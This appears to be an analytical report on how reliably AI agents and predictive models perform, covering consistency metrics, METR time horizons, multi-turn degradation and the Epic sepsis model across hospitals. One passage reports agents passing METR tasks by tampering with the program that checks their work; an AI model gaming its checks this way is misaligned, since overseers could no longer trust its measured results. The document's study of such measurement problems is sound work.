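The chance that an agent succeeds on a task at least once in k independent attempts, often written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that it succeeds every time, written pass^k, is pᵏ. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ enormously on these measures:

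| Agent | Accuracy | At least once in 5 | All 5 | True outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, always fails the other 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% | 0.04 |

The first agent is better for unattended work, because its failures are predictable. The second may be better for writing code if good tests can pick out a correct attempt, because five attempts will almost always include one.

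Real agents fall between these extremes. The accuracy and disagreement rate of the 72.3% τ-bench agent imply that it would succeed at least once in two attempts on about 85% of tasks, and both times on about 59%. When τ-bench came out in 2024, the best agents succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of tasks, according to The Working Prototype's blog post *build for reliability*. Accuracy has risen a lot since then, but Princeton's *Key Findings* still describes a substantial gap between the two measures for every model tested.

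### Wording, faults and confidence

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults and changed formats. Scores for robustness to rewording varied much more, and several models lost much of their accuracy on GAIA when questions were reworded. The team suggests that an agent which reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different web search and build its later steps on the results. In τ-bench, few sequences of actions are valid, so a misreading tends to affect later steps less.

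The result for tool faults is weaker evidence than it looks. The team's program triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so if the experiment followed the pseudocode, the agent had to deal with a fault on only about 2% of calls.

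Testing the effect of rewording a prompt requires repeated runs with the same wording for comparison. Suppose two runs with the original wording disagree on 19% of tasks, and two runs with different wordings disagree on 25%. Rewording then adds only 6 percentage points, because the other 19 would have occurred without it.

Recent models, especially Claude models, are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, although overconfidence was still severe on τ-bench. Discrimination, which is whether an agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right, improved less consistently. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its ratings to decide which results to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it started so low that most models' ratings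 there were still about as useful as random ones. On GAIA it didn't noticeably improve, and some of the newest models did worse.

Faulty tasks can distort these measurements too. If an agent solves a task but the answer key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. Removing the 24 faulty airline tasks improved calibration but did not reliably improve consistency.

### How much the composite score can show

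The composite score rises slowly partly because of how the team constructed it. Suppose an old agent always solves 20 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 80. A new agent always solves 60 tasks, including those 20, and solves each of the other 40 half the time. Accuracy rises from 20% to 80% and no task's success rate falls, but outcome consistency drops from 1 to 0.6.

Predictability can fall in the same way. An agent that always reports its average success rate p as its confidence scores 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.91 at 10% accuracy and 0.75 at 50%. So an agent that improves from very low to middling accuracy can lose points on both measures. On GAIA, a buyer who went by the composite score would choose an agent with 20.0% accuracy (0.76) over one with 34.7% accuracy (0.72).

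Equal weighting also affects the result, because it leaves outcome consistency with only a ninth of the composite score. Two-ninths depend on whether the agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time, which matters to an auditor or a budget holder but perhaps not to someone who only needs the right answer. Another two-ninths cover tool faults and changed formats, where most models had little room to improve. The choice of benchmarks matters too, since the two show different amounts of progress. The team also used only one agent design on each benchmark.

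Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, three members of the team, defended their approach in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the paper. They say they chose the metrics before running the experiments and deliberately separated them from accuracy. In their view, accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, and reliability concerns the nature of the failures. They accept that the metrics are partly subjective, and that progress in reliability can be slower than progress in accuracy without being slow. They doubt a straight-line projection of their earlier results, which would have reached 100% in three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

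The narrower finding, that agents often fail at tasks they have just completed, doesn't depend on the weights and is probably more useful to an operator. The tests may understate the problem for products that run at a higher temperature. The outcome score also records only success or failure, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

### The same task over several messages

People often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affected 15 models of the time. The study split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal how fast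 he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

Scores were 39% lower on average when the models received the instruction one piece at a time than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming. When models received all the pieces together as a bulleted list, they kept about 95% of their original scores, so the rephrasing explains little of the loss. The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on their own wrong attempts. Translating a document two sentences at a time caused no clear loss in the two models tested, probably because a model can finish each part separately.

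The researchers ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. Their measure of ability, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, fell by 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which they call unreliability, rose by 112%. They conclude that the models mainly lost reliability. But four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail. On those, the 90th percentile stays at 100 as long as two of the ten runs succeed, so a model that went from ten successes to three would show no loss of ability.

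Lowering the temperature helped much less when the instruction was spread over several messages. With the instruction in one message, setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero shrank the gap between its good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. With several messages, a gap of about 30 points remained, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse than their simulated ones, because the simulated users never changed their minds or gave up. That is plausible but not certain, since real users can also notice a wrong guess and correct it, while the simulated users only supplied the next piece of the instruction.

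Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a drop both in models working from memory and in systems that look up documents before answering.

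Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the test on five models and found losses of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and up to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. The 39% and 33% are shares of the original score, so they aren't directly comparable with these percentage-point losses. Grok scored highest with full instructions, but Luna lost the least when the instructions came in pieces.

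They also replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the final message again. On pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Rerunning the failed conversations unchanged would probably also have produced some successes. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time. They took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and repeated it twice at temperature zero. Only 43 of the 60 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or no change) all three times. Replacing all the earlier replies raised the average score across all conversations only from 0.550 to 0.577. Lucky and unlucky reruns should roughly cancel out in that average.

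## How success depends on the task

The most widely used measure of how hard a task is for an AI agent is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure to estimate an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea and put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

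### Reading a time horizon off a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. For most of them, it paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

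p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/T50)ᵏ],

where t is the human time a task takes, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, T50 is the 50% time horizon and k describes how steeply success falls with length. When t equals T50, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which p(t) is 0.8, which works out as

T80 = T50 / 4^(1/k).

If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

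The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do any two hours of an employee's work. A long task also has to be a connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

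### Recent values and their limits

Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's developers. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

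*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next set of measurements, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main result, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand and best treated as approximate.

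Estimates of long horizons have always rested on few tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Each task therefore counted for about 7 percentage points of the success rate in that range, and one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

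The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, although the models were the same. Because GPT-5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small difference in success produces a large difference in its horizon. The 55% rise is equivalent to succeeding on about 59% of tasks at the old horizon instead of 50%.

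Another difficulty is that an agent can sometimes get a passing score by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that checks its work. METR searches for such runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three pass by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 57% if the reviewers discard those runs and 70% if it counts as success. The first choice puts the 50% horizon below a day, and the other two put it above. With so few long tasks, a modest amount of cheating can affect the estimated horizon more than a real difference between two models.

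### A constant chance of failing

Why should an agent that can do an eight-hour task be unable to do a 16-hour one, if the second is just two of the first in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

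S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula would follow if long tasks were chains of smaller ones, all of which had to go right, and if agents rarely recovered from a mistake. It also lets us calculate any horizon from any other. The time horizon for success rate p is

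T_p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5),

so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 0.15 and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord assumed that horizons double every seven months, as they had since 2019. At that rate, these ratios imply that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would be a little under two years.

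Ord found that an exponential curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others. The exponential curve needs only one parameter per model instead of two. Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison and said that one was needed. He also left open whether the pattern would hold outside METR's tasks.

We can test the formula on later models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5. The table compares the formula's results, in minutes, with METR's estimates for three models on its older suite.

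| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from Ord's formula | 80% horizon METR estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |

The formula is close to METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available to Ord when he wrote, but not for Claude Opus 4.5. For a 27-minute task, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 94% chance of success, while METR's curve gives 80%. The formula therefore predicts 6 failures in 100 attempts, less than a third of the 20 that the curve predicts.

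The table also shows how much a buyer can miss by looking only at the 50% horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon didn't quite double. METR says that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the years, but any particular pair of models can differ from the overall trend.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

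In a footnote, Ord anticipated one reason for the gap. Some tasks are easier than others per minute of human time. Even if each task followed the constant-hazard formula perfectly, with its own half-life, the average over all of them would not.

Suppose that 60% of tasks, at every length, are of a kind for which the agent's half-life is 18 hours, and the other 40% are of a kind for which its half-life is 30 minutes. The average success rate is

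0.6 × 2^(−t/1080) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/30),

with t in minutes. At 27 minutes, this gives 80%. At 289 minutes, it gives 50%. These are Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizons, from a mix in which every task has a constant hazard. Success drops quickly at first, because the agent soon starts failing the hard tasks, and then slowly, because almost all its remaining successes are on easy ones.

The 60/40 split is invented, and many other mixes would fit. But METR has direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had shared GPT-5's overall half-life of 137 minutes, the model would have succeeded in all six runs on at most about 6% of these tasks.

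Errors in the human completion times could also flatten the curve. If a task labelled as 20 minutes really takes two hours, the agent's failure lowers the measured success rate on short tasks. Such errors may account for part of the gap, but the published horizons alone can't separate their effect from that of real differences in difficulty.

People show a similar pattern. The people METR hired succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes. He also noted that combining results from people of different skill would make the success rate fall more slowly on longer tasks, even if each person had a constant hazard.

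The shape of the curve matters most at the success rates that businesses usually want. Here are three estimates of Claude Opus 4.5's 99% horizon:

- about 4 minutes, from Ord's formula with a half-life of 289 minutes;
- about 1 minute, from the 60/40 mix;
- about 7 seconds, from a logistic curve through the two measured horizons.

The second and third match the measurements at both 50% and 80% but differ by a factor of nine. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would depend heavily on any broken tasks. That seems right, since one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows.

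In the 60/40 mix, the agent's 99% horizon is about 16 minutes on the easy kind of task and 26 seconds on the hard kind. An operator benefits from being able to tell the two kinds apart, just as a clinic benefits from being able to tell routine cases from unusual ones.

### What happens as tasks get longer

METR's suite covers mostly one kind of work. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built a set of 396 tasks to compare three domains of work: writing code, researching on the web and processing documents. They sorted the tasks into four bands by the estimated time a person would need, with 33 tasks from each domain in each band. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times under each of two set-ups, completing 23,392 runs in total.

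In the standard set-up, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. Six of the ten models did better in the longest band than in the one before, and Llama 3.3 70B gained 17 points. The average rise of 1.6 points is too small to mean much with 99 tasks in a band. But if agents simply had a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, success should have fallen a great deal between those two bands.

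Differences between kinds of work explain much of this. For each kind, the table gives the average share of a task that the models completed, counting partial credit.

| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Longer coding tasks were much harder for agents than shorter ones, but longer document tasks were barely harder. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a coding task of the same length needs 15 to 25. An agent can load a file in one step, whereas a person has to read every page. The time a task takes a person therefore predicts its difficulty for an agent fairly well in programming, but poorly when the task is long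 only because people read slowly.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant chance of failure would predict, but this depends on how task length is measured. They assume that tasks in the third band are about four times as long as those in the first. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴ = 33% for the third band, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. In human time, though, a task of 30 minutes or more is at least six times as long as one of 5 minutes or less. That lowers the prediction to at most 0.758⁶ = 19%, below the observed rate. For the best models, success falls more slowly than a constant chance of failure per unit of human time would predict. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks, which predicts at most 17% for the longest, since they are at least 24 times as long, but it succeeded on 79.8%.

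The paper also recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%. That doesn't follow, because if a job becomes ten short tasks and all ten have to succeed, the chance of completing the job is 0.929¹⁰, or 48%. Splitting helps if somebody can check each piece and have the agent redo the failures. With one retry per piece, the chance rises to about 95% if retries succeed as often as first attempts. That assumption is optimistic, because agents often fail repeatedly at the same task.

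In the second set-up, the agent could save notes that it saw again at every step. This common remedy improved no model's results on the longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's score from 0.85 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues think that writing and rereading notes used up steps and space that the agent needed for the work.

#### Counting steps instead of minutes

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured task length directly in steps. If each step succeeds with probability r, the formula for a run of tasks predicts that all H steps will succeed with probability r^H. Mittal tested nine models on four artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions, and this formula fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

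The formula fitted much less well on the one task that required tools, in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain from link to link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every trial at two and four steps and in 87% at eight. From that, the formula would predict 0.87² = 76% at 16 steps, but the model succeeded in 13% of trials. GPT-4o mini fell from 100% at four steps to 20% at eight. A test that stopped at four steps would have missed both declines.

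The study's tasks are synthetic and its models are old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so its numbers don't describe current agents. Its projections also don't follow from its own figures. Mittal gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% might come from averaging r^H over many models and tasks, where r is per-step reliability and H is the number of steps. That average would fall more slowly than the average r raised to the power H, for the same reason that a mix of half-lives does. But the paper presents the 42% as a projection from the average reliability.

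Mittal also argues that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, citing a fall in the share of correct steps from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. But Mittal found that agents rarely recover after an error. If so, that share would fall even with a constant chance of a first error.

Mittal investigated the cause of this decline by shortening the history that the agent could see while keeping the number of steps the same. Success then fell faster as tasks got longer. On these tasks at least, the decline seems to come from the number of steps that depend on one another rather than the length of the history, and cutting the agent's history to save money removes information it needs.

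### Why length is not enough

Ord pointed out that people quickly do some things AI systems can't, such as simple spatial reasoning, and spend a long time on others that a computer finishes at once, such as rote mathematics. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurements to tasks such as driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

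Models also differ in which kinds of task they do best. In Khanal and colleagues' two longer bands, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 68.2% of web-research tasks and 12.1% of coding tasks, while GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 50.0% and 77.3%, respectively. A single horizon for each model would not help someone choose between them.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. The models did better on questions that people found easier, but even the larger ones had no level of difficulty below which they could be trusted to make no mistakes. Earlier models often avoided answering, whereas larger models trained to follow instructions were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers often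 missed the errors.

Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions than those older models did, but it is still hard to find a range of tasks easy enough that models reliably succeed. The four best models in Khanal and colleagues' study each failed 5% to 7% of tasks that take a person five minutes or less.

Work that calls for judgement seems to be harder still. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America notes that developers can train models on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and that a choice of research direction is much harder to check. METR's suite had consisted of tasks that a computer can check, so its horizons probably overstated how well the models do at work in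 general.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

If length is one of several things that make a task hard, a better forecast should use the others too. The logistic curve for time horizons can be rewritten to show how. It is the same as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d))),

where d is the logarithm of the task's length and a is the logarithm of the agent's 50% horizon. In other words, d is what the task demands, a is the agent's ability, and success depends on the difference between them. Educational testers use the same formula for students and exam questions. Nothing in it requires the demand to be time.

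In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced the single scale with 18. Each scale has a written guide for rating how much a question demands of something, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field. A language model applies the guides, so nobody has to rate thousands of questions by hand. A tested model's profile lists its ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much like a 50% time horizon.

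The researchers then trained a program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. They tested the approach on 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. Its predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, and the advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data. The predictions were still less accurate for an unfamiliar benchmark than for new questions from a familiar one.

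Matching 200 payments to invoices and deciding whether a late-paying customer deserves more time might each take someone in an accounts department half an hour. Measured by time horizon, they are equally hard. Rating each job's demands would show that the first mostly requires sustained attention and the second an understanding of other people. The department could then compare those demands with the model's profile.

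The approach can only distinguish tasks by the demands that somebody thought to write down. If a task is hard because a spreadsheet has an undocumented column, scales for reasoning or knowledge will not capture that difficulty. The tests also used benchmark questions, which are tidier than most jobs, so the approach's accuracy on long agent tasks remains to be shown.

### Success on paid work

OpenAI has published success rates for the work its researchers give to coding agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report on the figures, says agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

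Success rates on these tasks don't fit a constant hazard either. Tasks in the second band are twice as long as those in the first, so a constant hazard would reduce the success rate from 46% to about 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. As with METR's tasks, some of the longer ones are probably easy for their length.

The kind of work made a larger difference than doubling the task's length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing code for the systems that run them. Some of these jobs may also be longer than others, so the kind of work may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which makes the rise since March hard to interpret.

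Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these figures and similar ones from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks using a general index of model capability were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

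Part of the difference comes from whom METR timed. It timed capable newcomers, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which would explain much of the gap but not all of it. The rest could come from vague instructions and messy code. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Naam's headline is too strong, because METR's charts measure what METR says they measure. But a manager who took "a working week" to mean a week of ordinary office work would expect far too much.

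Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a smaller and more direct test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and compared the results with what it expects of an employee. None met that standard, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own capability index. The tasks were real paid work, but they came from a single employer and are a small sample.

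## How performance differs between places, populations and users

An AI system that does well in one workplace may do badly at the same task in another. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, because many run the same software and record what happens to each patient. One closely studied model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs.

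### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, it gave each patient a score based on their health record. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

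Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

The two tests counted different things, so the hospital isn't the only reason for the lower figure. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to the government's and didn't credit the model for alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong,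 but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

The sepsis model's measured performance depended heavily on when its scores were taken. The first version's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually order because they already suspect an infection. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later evaluation of this problem on 77,000 patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC in that evaluation fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment began, so the model was no better than chance as an early warning at that hospital.

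### Why hospitals differ

Another team tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs for nine hospitals, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, while two where fewer than 5% had sepsis shared the highest. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without the two lowest-scoring ones. The sepsis rate therefore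 distinguishes two unusually difficult hospitals but is a poor guide to the order of the other seven.

A sepsis model can have a lower AUROC in a hospital where sepsis is more common if the other patients there are also sicker. The AUROC depends on who the patients without sepsis are, but not directly on how common sepsis is. Suppose a model ranks a sepsis patient above someone with a sprained ankle 95% of the time, and above someone who is very ill for another reason 70% of the time. In a hospital where 80% of the patients without sepsis have minor complaints, the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. In a hospital where only 20% do, it is 0.75, even though the model ranks each kind of pair equally well in both.

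Results for the second version of Epic's model fit this explanation. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost every patient looks ill. The AUROC for whole hospital visits was 0.89, but in about two-thirds of those visits the emergency department sent the patient home. For the patients it admitted, the AUROC was 0.75.

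### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Each health system can train this version on its own patients, which should reduce differences between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

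| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version of the sepsis model beat the old one at every site, where the old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But large differences between sites remained after local tuning, and which site looks best depends on the metric. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon, because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. Thresholds also don't transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of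 its sepsis cases.

The four-system study suggests several causes. Sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, while most at Michigan and Oregon did not. Emory and MetroHealth also had many more short visits: the median visit lasted about five hours, compared with roughly a day at the other two. Short visits add easy comparisons, which raise the AUROC.

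Another cause is when blood counts become available, which depends more on the laboratory than on the patients. The model can't give a dependable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having one. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Catching 60% of the remaining cases therefore means catching about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Faster blood tests might improve detection at Michigan more than further training of the model would.

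Changing the definition of sepsis can affect measured performance almost as much as changing the hospital. On the same patients, Dutta and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three definitions in common use. A buyer comparing published figures from two hospitals needs to check that both used the same definition. The unit of measurement also affects the result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports 0.86 for version 2 when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each score counts separately. The second figure is closer to the situation of a nurse looking at a single score.

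Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In the four-system study, counting only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis lowered the AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant decline when they counted only scores from before treatment. However, their AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common early check for sepsis.

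Neither study found large differences in performance by sex or ethnicity beyond those explained by the underlying sepsis rate. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, but it fell from 0.95 for the least urgent emergency patients to 0.74 for the most urgent. This model's performance depends much more on how ill patients are when they arrive than on their demographic group.

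An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health-technology reporter, that the research in the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues mostly covered first-generation models. That is true, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025. The meta-analysis also shows that a hospital can't tell how well a model will perform there from an average, even an accurate one. Epic's model for predicting general deterioration had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost exactly what Epic reported, but it ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in a single study.

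### WILDS

The same problem appears well outside medicine. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets that record each example's domain, such as a hospital, camera, country or reviewer. Some of the datasets test models only on domains that were absent from training. In others, the training data includes all the test domains but in different proportions, and a model's score is usually its accuracy on the domain where it does worst.

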